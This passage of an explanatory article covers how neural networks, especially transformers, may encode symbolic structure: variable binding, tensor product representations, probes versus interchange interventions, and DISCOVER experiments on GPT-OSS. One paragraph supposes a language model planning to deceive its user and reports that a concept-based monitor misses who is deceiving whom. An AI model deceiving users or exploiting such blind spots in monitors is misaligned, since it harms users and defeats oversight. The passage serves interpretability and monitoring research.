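# Symbolic structure, variable binding and relations in neural network weights and activations

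## Symbols, variables and the places a network can store them

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something else, as the word "Ann" stands for a person. A symbol system is a set of symbols and relations that combine them into larger structures, such as sentences, equations and lines of computer code. Holyoak and Hummel define both terms this way in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (2000), and note that for some time most cognitive scientists took it as an axiom that human intelligence rests on such a system. Artificial neural networks have no symbols in their design. They compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and learn by adjusting other numbers to improve their outputs. In the 1980s some researchers argued that such networks could explain thinking without a symbol system. In the best-known reply, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a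 person who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", but that nothing in those networks ensured that a network that learned one would also learn the other.

Neural networks have become the strongest systems in language, mathematics and programming, where symbols had seemed indispensable. To explain this, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks build symbolic structure out of their vectors, although nobody designed it in. Whether they do depends on what counts as symbolic structure.

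### Who loves what

The text "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" is a variant of an example in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025). The names and the foods are symbols. "Loves" expresses a relation, which is a link between things in definite positions. Written as loves(x, y), it has one position for the lover and one for the thing loved. The letters x and y are variables, and in the first clause x has the value Ann and y has the value pie. Much of the literature uses the terms "role" and "filler" instead, where a role is a position and a filler is whatever occupies it. Binding means recording that a particular filler occupies a particular role, or that a variable has a particular value. Unbinding means retrieving the filler for a given role.

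The example requires two kinds of binding. One assigns roles within a clause, so that Ann is the one who loves and pie is what she loves. The other keeps the clauses separate, so that Ann is paired with pie rather than jam. A list of the concepts present (Ann, Pete, loves, pie, jam) leaves out both facts, and "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie" produces the same list.

Representing symbols as vectors makes it hard to avoid losing their order. Researchers often describe a network's internal vector as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. In an illustration by McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Because addition ignores order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector, as would the expressions 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

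One solution is to give every pairing its own vector, with one for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. This removes the ambiguity, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words and ten roles would need half a million vectors, and nothing learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way because the number of concepts would grow so large. Other schemes need fewer stored vectors because they compute the vector for each pair from a filler vector and a role vector. The tensor product representation, for instance, multiplies the two and adds up the products for all the pairs.

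### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, layer ℓ computes

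h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, Attn is the attention part of the layer and MLP its feed-forward part. Since both parts only add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier layers have written.

Attention carries information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream at every token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current token with the keys at the tokens it can draw on, by taking dot products and scaling them. Softmax then turns these scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. Suppose the text ends with a question about what Ann loves, and the query at the last token scores 4 against the key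 at "pie" and 0 against the key at "jam". Between those two tokens, the proportions are then 0.98 and 0.02, so the head copies almost entirely from "pie". It is harder to explain how the key at "pie" came to match a question about Ann. Attention in a language model only reaches back to earlier text, so information about Ann can move forward to the vector at "pie", but information about the pie can't move back to the vector at "Ann".

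Queries, keys and values look much like variable binding. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets keys as roles and values as fillers, an analogy that holds best when the keys barely overlap and attention concentrates on a few tokens. But every transformer has queries, keys and values, even one with random weights, so their presence shows only that the architecture can support binding, not what a trained model uses them for.

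The feed-forward part works on each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. It projects the token's vector into more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Researchers have often located stored knowledge in this part.

All the matrices in this description consist of weights. Training sets them, and in most models they then stay the same for every input. The queries, keys, values and residual-stream vectors are activations, which the network computes for each input and then discards.

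### Three things that weights might hold

When people say that a network has something "in its weights", they may mean a fact or a procedure. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", it must have learned the link between tower and city in training, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A procedure might be a way of working out from any text which food belongs to which person. It doesn't need to contain any particular person or food, such as Ann or pie, just as a sorting program doesn't contain the lists it sorts. Some less common networks also have fast weights, which they rewrite while processing an input, so these weights can temporarily store information from the current text.

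Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for another. A model might store a million facts about who is whose mother and still have no general way to track mothers in a new story. Holyoak and Hummel make a related distinction between dynamic binding, which a system can make and undo as it runs, and static binding in long-term memory. They hold that a mind needs both, and that each must be able to call up the other.

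When a model's weights are fixed, a pairing that first appears in the input text must be stored in the activations. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses an example in which a text places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and the model has to name Bob's city. The weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but not the fact that this particular Bob lives there, which is true only in this text. If the model also answers correctly when the pairings are swapped, the difference between the two runs must lie in its activations, because the weights are the same in both.

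This argument is sound, but it does not settle what form the record takes. The activations might contain a tag that marks Ann and pie as a pair, which Feng and Steinhardt call a binding ID, or they might only preserve the order of the words until a question appears.

### Reading activations and swapping them

The simplest way to look for such a record is with a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each with a property of interest (say, whether the person named is the lover or the one loved), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. If the classifier succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the property is decodable from the activations. Even this modest conclusion needs controls, since a flexible probe can memorise. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes one control, which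 is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones.

A probe with a suitable control can distinguish a bound structure from a list of concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined a proposed method for monitoring language models that reads active concepts from directions in the residual stream corresponding to words. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a monitor would also need to identify who is deceiving whom. In three models of 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes recovered who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full residual stream. The probes did worse on the concept directions alone than on a random subspace of the same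 size. The activations therefore contained role information that the concept readout lost.

Finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. The probe is a separately trained classifier, and the network's later layers may never read the pattern it detects. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network in which a probe finds information that by design has no effect on the output. The same mismatch occurs in networks that were not designed to produce it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count up to ten objects, which it did with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, probes could identify the total count from the image patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different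 count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing the activations changed the answer from one object to two, or from two to one.

The final-layer result partly follows from the architecture. The model takes its answer from a separate summary token, so information that reaches the object patches after the last attention step cannot affect the output. The middle-layer result is a bigger problem for probing, because the activations there did affect the output and the probe gave little sign of it. Language models show a similar gap between what a probe detects and what affects behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into finer features and deleted some of them from the model's activations. Deleting features chosen partly for how strongly they were active flipped the model's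 behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as deleting the features closest to the probe's direction.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it. The replacement in the counting experiment is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then reruns the base with part of its activations replaced by the corresponding part from the source. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z, so that it answers 6 on the base (1, 2, 3). If the researcher replaces the activations at that location with those from the source (4, 5, 6), the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An answer of 15 would suggest that the location held the whole sum, 9 that it held only x, and 6 that the rest of the network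 didn't use it. A probe can show only whether x + y is readable at that location, whereas swapping activations lets the researcher test a definite prediction for every pair of inputs.

Interventions can also mislead, because combining states from two runs may produce a state that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found such departures with three common methods, including a replication of one that Feng and Steinhardt use. Often this is harmless, since later layers may ignore the difference, but the unnatural state can also activate a pathway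 that is normally inactive, so that the network gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites both a demonstration of this problem and a reply disputing how common it is in practice. A successful swap is still much better evidence than a successful probe that the network uses the information, especially when the edited state stays close to natural ones.

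### Four tests

A network can arrive at the answer "pie" in many ways, some more symbolic than others. Four tests help distinguish them.

The first question is whether role and filler are separable. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) sets a strict requirement that the same symbols represent lion and monkey in both larger-than(lion, monkey) and preys-on(lion, monkey). Holyoak and Hummel likewise require that binding leave the role and filler unchanged. A weaker requirement is only that a fixed operation can recover the filler from its role, without new learning for each filler. A scheme can meet the weaker requirement and fail the strict one, so it matters which one a result supports.

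Another test of a scheme is whether it works with new fillers. Holyoak and Hummel describe a network that failed this test in 1992. Mark St. John had trained it on a million short texts in which, for example, John decides to go to a restaurant and then drives a jeep there. Given a text in which George had decided to go to the airport, the network's output typically had him going to the restaurant or the beach. It had learned which destinations occur, but not that people drive to the place they decide on. Fillers can be new to different degrees, from a familiar word in an unfamiliar role to a word that never occurred in training, and success at one degree does not guarantee success at the next.

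The third test, whether behaviour depends on the scheme, requires interventions like those just described. Researchers can also delete the supposed record instead of swapping it. If accuracy then falls sharply, that is good evidence that the network uses the record. Correct answers after the deletion are only weak evidence that the record is unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

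The final test is whether one part can change while the rest stays the same. If we replace the activations for "pie" with those for "tea", the model should answer that Ann loves tea and still answer that Pete loves jam. Both answers need checking, because an edit that overwrote the whole text could also produce the first. McCoy and colleagues tried this stricter test on a sentence in which a clever doctor helped a lawyer. They moved "clever" from the doctor's position to the lawyer's, and the network behaved as if the doctor had helped a clever lawyer, with no change in who helped whom.

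## How tensor products store bound symbols in vectors and matrices

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn use the term systematicity for the link between understanding "John loves Mary" and understanding "Mary loves John", and hold that thoughts are linked in the same way. Someone who learned English from a phrase book would lack this systematicity. They might memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they learned each phrase as a separate item.

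Native speakers are different, and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the difference to how sentences are built from parts. If "John" and "Mary" can each fill either position around "loves", anyone who can build one sentence can build the other. They conclude that the thoughts the two sentences express must also consist of the same parts in different positions. They extend the argument to animals, and bet that no creature can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle without also being able to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

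The networks of the time had no such parts. Suppose a unit becomes active when the network represents that John loves Mary. Only the unit's label has parts, and the network would run the same way under any other label. A set of features such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object} leaves John-subject unrelated to John-object, and it doesn't show which features belong to the same clause. If we add Bill-subject, hates and Sally-object, the set fits "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. Making the features more specific solves that problem, but then the network needs about as many features as there are sentences.

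Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one could wire a network to run a symbol system. The symbols would then explain thought, and the network would explain only how the brain implements them. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as a rival theory. Either the networks fail to explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with sentence-like structure. A third option would be to explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that "nobody has given any indication of how to do it".

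### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered one, the tensor product representation. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector, and a structure is the sum of these products over all its bindings:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

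Suppose cats is (2, 1), dogs is (0, 3), subject is (1, 0) and object is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a matrix, written here row by row:

cats ⊗ subject = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

dogs ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [3, 3]]

S = [[2, 0], [4, 3]]

To recover the subject, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions, and multiplying S by it gives (2 − 0, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is cats. The corresponding vector for the object is (0, 1), and multiplying S by it gives (0, 3), which is dogs. Smolensky calls these unbinding vectors. Multiplying S by any vector u gives the sum of the fillers, each scaled by the dot product of its role with u, so an unbinding vector leaves only the filler we want.

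"Dogs chase cats" gives the matrix [[2, 2], [4, 1]]. The same two vectors recover dogs as the subject and cats as the object from this matrix, even though the fillers add up to (2, 4) in both sentences.

The unbinding vectors depend only on the roles, so they also work for new fillers. If birds is (5, 0), we can subtract dogs ⊗ object from the matrix for "cats chase dogs" and add birds ⊗ object, which gives [[7, 5], [1, 0]]. Unbinding now gives (5, 0) for the object and still gives (2, 1) for the subject. The algebra therefore lets us use new fillers and change one part without changing the other. We can also recover a role from its filler. Multiplying the original matrix from the left by (½, 0), the unbinding vector for cats, gives (1, 0), the subject role.

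Role and filler are separable in the weaker sense, since a fixed operation can recover either one from the binding given the other, but binding changes them, and Holyoak and Hummel require that it not do so. The similarity between two bindings, measured by dot product, is the similarity of the fillers multiplied by the similarity of the roles. If two fillers have a dot product of zero, their bindings also have a dot product of zero, even when they share a role. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that bound things by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought. A designer can make bindings that share a role more similar by giving all the fillers a common component, but this makes the fillers harder to tell apart.

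### Roles that overlap

A simpler choice would be perpendicular roles, with subject as (1, 0) and object as (0, 1). Each column of the matrix would then be a slot holding one filler. Many early networks used slots. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions.

Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, points out that slots put a hard limit on the number of positions, and that nothing the network learns about a filler in one slot carries over to a similar slot. Overlapping role vectors give similar roles similar codes, so learning about one can help with the other.

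Unbinding is exact even if the role vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as those in use are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But nearly parallel roles can amplify errors. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (1, 0.1), the unbinding vector for the subject is (1, −10), which multiplies any error in the second column of the matrix by ten.

Exact unbinding fails when the role vectors are linearly dependent. Suppose we add a third role, indirect object, with the vector (2, 1), which is the sum of subject (1, 0) and object (1, 1). Putting horses in the new role then gives the same matrix as making horses both subject and object. The vector (1, −1), which should return only the subject, now also returns horses. No other vector would work, because any vector whose dot product is 1 with subject and 0 with object has a dot product of 1 with their sum. A role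 space of N dimensions can therefore keep at most N roles exactly separate at one time.

### Larger structures and what they cost

A matrix with one role for lovers and another for things loved cannot hold "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", because adding the two clauses puts both people in one role and both foods in the other. Smolensky describes the same confusion with pairs of letters, where ab and cd together look like ad and cb. One remedy is to bind the members of each clause directly to each other:

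loves ⊗ Ann ⊗ pie + loves ⊗ Pete ⊗ jam

This sum keeps the pairs separate, but how well it works depends on the roles someone has chosen. It also takes a lot of storage, because a product of two vectors with 1,000 numbers each has a million numbers, and a product of three has a billion.

Nested structures need roles for positions at every depth. In the tree [cats [chase dogs]], cats is on the left, chase is on the left of the right branch, and dogs is on the right of the right branch. Smolensky gives each such position its own role vector. He proves that a single linear operation extracts the right branch of any tree by deleting everything on the left and moving everything on the right up one level. The same operation extracts [chase dogs] from this tree and [eat grass] from [cows [eat grass]]. Extracting the left branch and joining two trees into one are also linear.

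This answers a second demand by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted processes that respond to the form of a representation, such as one that takes any expression "P and Q" and produces P. Smolensky's operation transforms the whole vector in this way at once, without first unbinding the words. Here, too, the size grows quickly, and Smolensky called the growth "potentially prohibitive". A binary tree with ten levels of branching has 2,047 positions, so independent role vectors and fillers of 1,000 numbers would require about two million numbers.

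### Compressing the product

One way to save space is to keep only part of the product. Smolensky notes that Touretzky and Hinton's rule-following network, built in the 1980s, amounted to a product of three vectors with only the main diagonal kept. Vector symbolic architectures compress the product more systematically, so that a binding has the same length as the vectors it combines. *Attention as Binding* lists their three operations: binding, addition to combine several bindings, and permutation (shuffling a vector's entries in a fixed way) to mark order or depth. A bound pair can therefore serve as the filler in another binding without making the result any longer.

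The best-known example is Plate's holographic reduced representations (1995), which bind by circular convolution. This is equivalent to forming the tensor product and then adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. For two-number vectors it gives

(a, b) ⊛ (c, d) = (ac + bd, ad + bc)

With the vectors used above, compression makes cats ⊛ object and dogs ⊛ object both equal (3, 3), so no method of unbinding could tell them apart.

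The loss is usually less severe than it looks in two dimensions. Vector symbolic architectures use long vectors with random entries, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the loss appears as noise spread over many entries. Unbinding returns a vector that resembles the right filler, and the system picks the closest match from a list of known fillers. This works for any filler on the list, but a new filler stays noisy because the system has no clean copy to match it to, so saving space weakens the guarantee for new fillers.

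### The same matrix as a memory

So far the matrix has been a set of activations, computed for one sentence. But a matrix of weights can hold the same numbers. If we treat the roles as keys and the fillers as values, the sum becomes

W = v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …

and multiplying W by a key retrieves a value. This is an associative memory. Smolensky observes that forming the sum is mathematically identical to Hebbian learning, an old rule that strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. The activity of a unit in the tensor product corresponds to the strength of a connection in the memory.

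A memory of this kind usually receives the key itself rather than a specially computed unbinding vector. Multiplying W by k₁ gives

W k₁ = (k₁ · k₁) v₁ + (k₂ · k₁) v₂ + …

The first term is the right value, scaled by the squared length of the key. Every other stored value also appears, weighted by the dot product of its key with k₁. If all the keys have length 1, these weights are the cosines of the angles between them, so perpendicular keys do not interfere, but if two keys have a cosine of 0.6, looking up either one's value also adds 60% of the other's. The keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) from the sentence example are not perpendicular, so their values mix. Multiplying [[2, 0], [4, 3]] by (1, 0) gives (2, 4), which is the sum of the vectors for cats and dogs, and the reversed sentence gives the same answer.

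Random keys with many dimensions overlap only a little. Smolensky calculates that two random unit vectors in N dimensions have an average overlap of about √(2/π(N − 1)), ignoring its sign. For N = 1,000 that is 0.025, so the overlaps with about 40 other keys add up to the strength of the right answer. He calls this estimate very conservative because it treats all the errors as having the same sign, when they have both signs and partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their total grows only with the square root of their number, and it takes about 1,000 pairs for it to become as large as the right value. Either way, the memory gets gradually worse as pairs are added, whereas a set of separate slots makes no errors until it is full.

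The delta rule, also known as the Widrow–Hoff rule, reduces the interference by changing the weights only by the difference between the desired value and the value that the memory currently returns. After repeated presentations of the two pairs in the example, it converges to [[2, −2], [1, 2]], which returns cats for (1, 0) and dogs for (1, 1) exactly. This matrix is the sum of each filler multiplied by its unbinding vector, so the weights already include the correction that the reader of a tensor product has to make at retrieval. The rule works whenever the keys are linearly independent.

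Keys that are themselves structures are often not linearly independent. Suppose each key is the sum of a country bound to one role and an attribute bound to another. The keys for France's capital and Japan's currency then add up to the same total as those for France's currency and Japan's capital. Since the memory is linear, it can recall all four values correctly only if Paris + yen = euro + Tokyo. Ordinary word vectors need not satisfy that equation, and when they don't, the memory gets at least one of the four facts wrong. Smolensky proves this for any four strings of the form ax, bx, ay and by, and concludes that such memories will often need extra units to detect combinations. Using the tensor product of country and attribute as the key also works, because the four products are independent if the two countries are independent and so are the two attributes.

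### Are the constituents really there?

On a computer's tape, the expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A". The matrix [[2, 0], [4, 3]] does not contain cats in that way. No column has a 2 above a 1, because the 1 from cats and the 3 from dogs have been added to make 4. Fodor and McLaughlin made this their main objection in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They argued that in a classical system a part is present whenever the whole is, so it can cause things to happen, whereas in a tensor product only the sum is present. In their view, the vectors that went into the sum are only a mathematical description of it, and they cannot cause anything because they are not present.

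In his reply, Smolensky accepted that the causes are the activities of individual units. He held that the constituents belong to a higher-level description, which explains why those activities lead to systematic behaviour but adds no further causes. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, was not persuaded. On his reading, Smolensky's vectors encode classical trees whose structure explains compositionality "acausally". Fodor compared this to the offer of a free lunch.

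The objection is right that no group of units holds the subject filler separately, but it doesn't clearly follow that the filler is causally idle. Suppose a later layer multiplies the matrix by (1, −1). Replacing cats changes that layer's output, while replacing dogs with any other filler does not. By the standard of an interchange intervention, the subject filler therefore affects what the network does.

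If no later layer reads the matrix that way, Fodor and McLaughlin have a much stronger case. The same four numbers are also the sum of (2, 4) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 3) ⊗ (0, 1), with a different pair of fillers in a different pair of roles. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either description. The rest of the network could give one, if its weights extract (2, 1) and (0, 3) rather than (2, 4) and (0, 3). Whether the constituents do anything therefore depends on the particular network and can't be determined from the algebra alone.

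Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted systematicity to follow necessarily from the architecture, but tensor products do not guarantee this. A designer could build a network that uses the matrix for "cats chase dogs" correctly and ignores the one for "dogs chase cats". But a designer could also give a symbol system a grammar that allows "cats" only as a subject. Both kinds of system are systematic only if we also assume that the same fillers can go in every position and that the same operations apply to them there.

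Smolensky's construction shows how a network could have structured representations without a unit for every combination, which refutes the claim that nobody could explain this. He and Dolan also used it to build a working system that matched rules against symbolic structures, bound variables and carried out the rules' actions. The construction and the system show that such networks are possible, but their designers chose the roles, vectors and operations by hand. Smolensky wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the day did not seem powerful enough for a network to discover representations of language by itself.

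Better learning methods do not guarantee that a network will learn tensor product binding. Training rewards correct outputs, and a network could answer every training question correctly while using unrelated vectors for cats as subject and cats as object. The difference would appear only when cats occurred in a position where the network had never seen them, or when someone changed the network's activations and observed the effect.

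## Testing trained networks for tensor product structure

A trained network comes without labels for roles and fillers. To test whether it uses tensor products, researchers have to propose a set of roles, work out the vectors those roles would produce, and compare them with the network's actual vectors. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). The 2019 version applied to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The 2026 study extends it to several other kinds of network, including large language models.

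### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

The simplest case is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder compresses the list into one vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a held-out test set. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and their positions.

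To find out how, the researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about what counts as a position. They then write down a formula for the vector,

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

and adjust the filler vectors f, the role vectors r, the matrix W and the constant vector b until E comes as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. Finally they take new lists, compute E for each, and give it to the decoder in place of the encoder's vector. The decoder has never trained on such vectors. The score is the proportion of lists for which its whole output is still correct.

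The formula needs W and b because a network can store the same structure in many different coordinates. Suppose one network codes A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, so that the pair CA is [3, 1]. Another might store the sum and difference of those numbers, [4, 2]. This coding holds the same information and is equally regular, but each number now depends on both letters. W converts between the two codings. It also reduces the tensor product, which has 400 numbers in this experiment, to the 64 numbers of the network's vector.

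McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C they assign these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-way | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
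| No positions | present | present | present | present |

With two-way positions, the decoders reversed at least 99.98% of the lists in all ten copies. Right-to-left positions did nearly as well, but left-to-right positions and the formula with no positions did poorly. These failures show that a good fit is not guaranteed. With left-to-right positions, for example, the formula implies that the vector for Q M Z, minus the one for Q S, plus the one for V S, equals the vector for V M Z, and this need not be true in a nonlinear network. Having more numbers to adjust does not guarantee a better fit either, since the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and did worse than the two-way scheme with 21.

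The result also holds for other networks. McCoy and colleagues trained four architectures, including two kinds of transformer, to copy lists, reverse them, or take letters alternately from the two ends. Two-way positions gave an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3% in the other. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, the formula with no positions also fitted fairly well. The structure the method finds therefore depends on what the task requires.

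Two-way positions can fit a network well even if it tracks position in only one direction. The formula can give the same vector to every role that is equally far from the end of the list, which makes it equivalent to the right-to-left scheme. The reversal networks may well count only from the end. To identify the roles a network uses, researchers would have to simplify a successful formula until any further cut reduced its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues did not do this, because they only wanted to know whether any tensor product fits.

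They also had to supply the roles themselves, which makes a poor fit hard to interpret. The best scheme for the sorting transformer scored only 87.1%, which could mean that the transformer's vectors are less regular or that nobody thought of the right roles. A version of DISCOVER from 2020 learned its own role scheme, but McCoy and colleagues preferred tasks where they already had a good idea of the roles, so that they could study how a network encodes positions without also having to discover the positions.

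### From full stops to whole prompts

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the vector at the full stop, the first place where the model can have information about the whole sentence. For each of seven open-weight models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3, they trained a decoder to write out the preceding sentence or word list from that vector alone. The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and usually right more than half the time for sentences with more varied grammar. A single wrong word counted as failure.

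McCoy and colleagues then fitted the formula to the full-stop vectors and passed its output to the same decoders. With subject, verb and object as the roles, accuracy on the simple sentences stayed at 100%. On the varied sentences, two-way word positions did much better than grammatical positions, even when they trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. The full-stop vectors seem to encode mainly word order.

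The decoders often did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, the decoder reproduced 71% of the varied sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's, although it had trained only on the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors are a noisy version of a tensor product, and that the decoder had learned to rely on the underlying regular pattern.

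That is plausible, but the formula had an advantage because it computed each vector from the actual words of the sentence, whereas the model's vector contained only what the model had kept. The higher score shows that a decoder trained without reference to the formula had learned to read a code very close to it, but it does not show that the missing words were still recoverable from the model's vector.

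These decoders are not part of the language models, so their success is little evidence of what the models themselves use. McCoy and colleagues next put the formula's vectors inside GPT-OSS and tested it on six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for everything in the prompt except the fixed instructions and worked examples, then let the model write its answer.

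The roles that worked best here have two parts, the filler's position in the sentence and the position of the vector that contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains the filler "spy" as well as "poet". The role of "spy" in that vector is "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun", and it has a different role in the vector at "helped". With roles of this kind, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. Simpler roles, under which each vector contains only its own token, did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information about several words.

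The scheme needs many roles, 1,130 for the passive task and 3,771 for the Python programs. In five of the six tasks it had more roles than the next best general scheme, two-way positions, which might partly explain its lead. But in the syllogism task it had fewer (1,772 against 1,956) and still did better. Another limitation is that the score counts correct answers rather than agreement with the original model. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right by itself, and we can't tell from a similar score with the formula's vectors whether it made the same mistakes.

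The largest loss was in arithmetic. The formula adds a separate contribution for each number, so it is badly suited to representing intermediate results that depend on two numbers jointly, such as −6 × 3. If GPT-OSS starts to multiply while it is still processing the expression, the replacement would remove some of those results. The experiment does not test this explanation, but the loss was small, which means that most of the information the model needs from the input vectors is which numbers and operators appeared in which positions.

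### Subtracting one pair and adding another

If a network's vectors are close to tensor products, the swap that replaced dogs with birds in the matrix for "cats chase dogs" should work on them too. For a list with left-to-right positions, the edit would be

vector for Q M Z − (Z as third) + (U as third) = vector for Q M U

The starting vector comes from the network, and the formula is used only for the two pairs. The edit changes every number in the vector because no number encodes only one letter. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to vectors from the letter networks and found that the decoder nearly always produced the output for the new list.

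They tried 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. Some edits changed a filler. For example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, edits to which function the program called worked 95% of the time, and edits to which variable it used worked 96% of the time.

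Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. From the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added "polite" as an adjective of the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would then put the sentence into the present tense as "The polite economists stop the tourists". Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. Moving a relative clause takes many such changes and can require one of the verbs to switch from singular to plural, but it worked 95.8% of the time. Since the model has to rewrite the entire sentence, these results also show that the edits left the rest of the structure intact.

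Under the two-part roles, every vector from "spy" onwards contains some record of "spy", so changing it to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet" means editing the vectors at "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop. McCoy and colleagues tested whether all these edits were needed by editing only the vectors at the word itself. Filler edits worked almost as well as before, but role edits became much less accurate. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token, while it spreads information about structure over the tokens that follow.

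The role edits are the more impressive result. Replacing the vector at "3" with the vector for "8" at every layer is much like giving the model an 8 as input. When an edit moves an adjective to a different role, the input still has the word in its original place, so the model has to use the edited role instead.

That record might still contain only each word's numbered position in the sentence. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits that move a word between the same numbered positions but different grammatical roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to describe "librarian" shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from a phrase modifying the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move also shifts it from fifth to eighth, but from the object to a phrase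 modifying the object. If the edits changed only word positions, an edit computed for one sentence should work equally well on the other.

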